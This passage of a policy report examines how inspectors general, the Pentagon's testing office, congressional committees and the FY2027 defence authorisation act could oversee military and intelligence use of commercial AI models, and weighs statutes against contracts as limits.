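Turner proposes that cleared reviewers write unclassified summaries for their colleagues, saying whether a system complies and why, without operational details. In his view, these summaries belong to the company, so the government has no authority to classify them. If that view is wrong, a reviewer who relied on it could lose a clearance or face prosecution. The framework offers the reviewer an outside lawyer and suspends the duty to report if the lawyer confirms a real risk.

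A public body would have a firmer legal position. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes that legislators create independent technical bodies, with security clearances, to verify that contractual safeguards work in classified systems. It also recommends that developers publicly report which safeguards their government contracts include and which they have waived.

The United States has a partial precedent in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members hold security clearances and examine counterterrorism programmes. The board concluded in a 2014 report that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records lacked a sound legal basis. Such bodies are fragile, though. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

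### Inspectors general and the Pentagon's testers

An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside an agency. The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to the Department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. In the location-data example, the inspector general could demand the purchase agreement, the legal opinion and the model's logs, then question the analyst. Neither the developer nor METR has comparable power.

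The inspector general can recommend changes or refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, but cannot order the analyst's office to stop. The defence secretary can halt an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence if that is necessary to protect national security, though the inspector general must then inform Congress. Many of the most worrying uses of AI involve such plans or intelligence. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump removed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's.

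Even so, an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw an analyst compiling illegal files on Americans could report it to the inspector general without first persuading anyone at OpenAI. Federal law generally protects defence contractors' employees from reprisals for reporting a violation of law connected with a contract, although different rules apply to intelligence agencies. The engineer would be less protected if the use was lawful but crossed one of the company's red lines.

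The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is another internal check. The director's office judges whether new systems work in realistic conditions, and because it is separate from the offices that buy them, it has less reason to overlook a failure. The Department recently cut the office in half. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls the cut a signal that the Department wants faster adoption without the rigorous testing in place since the 1980s. She also thinks the four companies' commercial models would probably fail the standards the military normally sets for critical systems. The smaller office can still do good work, but it will have to leave some systems unexamined.

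### What congressional committees can demand

Congressional committees can subpoena officials, company executives and documents. They can also write reporting duties into law and withhold money. Withholding money is often more effective than a subpoena, which an agency can fight for years, because the agency needs a budget every year. The Pentagon already has to notify the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to report annually on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. By law, the intelligence committees must be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities.

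Auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can examine some companies' records. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million generally have to allow this, and that should include agreements like those of July 2025. But the auditors would learn little from company records about how Claude Gov is used, because the prompts stay with the government.

Committees have less power in practice than they do formally. The majority party controls subpoenas and may not want to embarrass a president from its own party. Members can see classified material because of their office, but most of their staff cannot, and few members have the technical knowledge to question what they hear. Senator Mark Warner learned about the Mythos test from the National Security Agency's director and, according to a US official, misunderstood it. Forethought says that legislatures often lack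 access and capacity. It suggests auditing tools designed for automated government and more use of AI by legislators.

Forethought also sees a danger in replacing human staff with AI systems. A government that wants to do something illegal usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, delay or talk to a committee. If AI systems did most of that work, Congress would have fewer potential witnesses and would depend more on logs.

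### Where legislation stands

Congress is most likely to limit military AI through the annual defence authorisation act, because the act passes nearly every year. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act on 4 June, after heated debates about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Field (2026) described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

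By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the act.

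The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text dated 8 December, had no bill number yet and was not law. Its research and testing provisions include a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for drone-centred units. Another section covers the deputy directors of the operational testing office and access to its annual reports. These provisions are mainly about acquiring and securing autonomous systems. They leave open what the act will do about surveillance or suppliers' restrictions, which Congress would be more likely to address in the parts on intelligence and general policy.

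In early December, the main American rules on autonomous weapons were still in a Pentagon directive, and those on domestic surveillance were in laws written before these models existed. No federal statute appears to settle whether an AI supplier may impose limits stricter than the law. Congress could protect a supplier's right to do so, or it could require every supplier to accept any lawful use.

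*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the interest group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a system should meet standards for privacy, robustness and human oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract. The developer would document the system's tests, known failures and appropriate uses. ARI would also make semi-autonomous operation the default, with full autonomy as an exception for particular missions. Certification before purchase makes sense for choices that are hard to reverse once a system is in service, but it could not reveal a later change of mission.

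### Statute or contract?

A contract binds only the parties that signed it. When Anthropic refused to drop its red lines, the Pentagon could turn to companies with weaker ones. A statute would remove that option by applying the same limit to every supplier and to software the military writes itself. Tillipman adds that legislators debate laws in public and answer to voters, and that laws are more durable than contracts, which officials and companies negotiate in private and can amend quickly. She also notes that the administration is removing many standard procurement rules, which leaves more to what each company can negotiate.

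A statute could also protect people whom neither party to a contract has much reason to consider. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement bans mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has worried American allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Congress might not protect foreigners either, because they do not vote, but allied governments could at least lobby publicly for that protection.

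The usual objection to legislation is that it is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the bill had not become law when that Congress ended. Hassabis's warning about drawing lines years in advance applies to statutes as well as company charters, and a bad statute is harder to fix.

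The speed of lawmaking matters less if the law regulates conduct instead of technology. A ban on tracing the owners of every phone near a naval base would not go out of date when a new model appeared. Rosen observes that updating an internal policy such as Directive 3000.09 also usually takes too long to keep pace with AI. Contracts can change faster, as OpenAI's did in March, but that change took heavy public pressure.

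LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that, besides writing rules in advance, Congress should approve major AI systems before the executive branch deploys them, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. If a few systems came to do most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. Congressional approval suits a handful of very important systems but would be unworkable for every new version of Claude or ChatGPT. Legislators would also need independent experts to tell them what they were approving.

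Another objection is that a statute could bind commanders too tightly. In the earlier example, a captain's warship faces several fast boats at night. If the law required a person to approve every shot, the crew might be killed. Even a law with an exception for self-defence might not protect them if Congress drafted the exception narrowly. Turner's framework exempts defences against incoming weapons and uncrewed vehicles in flight, but not against boats with people aboard, so it would not help this captain.

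Congress could exempt defences against attacks too fast for people to handle, as the directive already does. For other emergencies, it could let a named senior official waive the rule, as long as the official told the defence committees within a few days. The captain could then act within the law, and the committees would learn how often the Pentagon used the exception. If the official didn't have to tell anyone outside the Department, the decision would stay inside the Department, as it does now.
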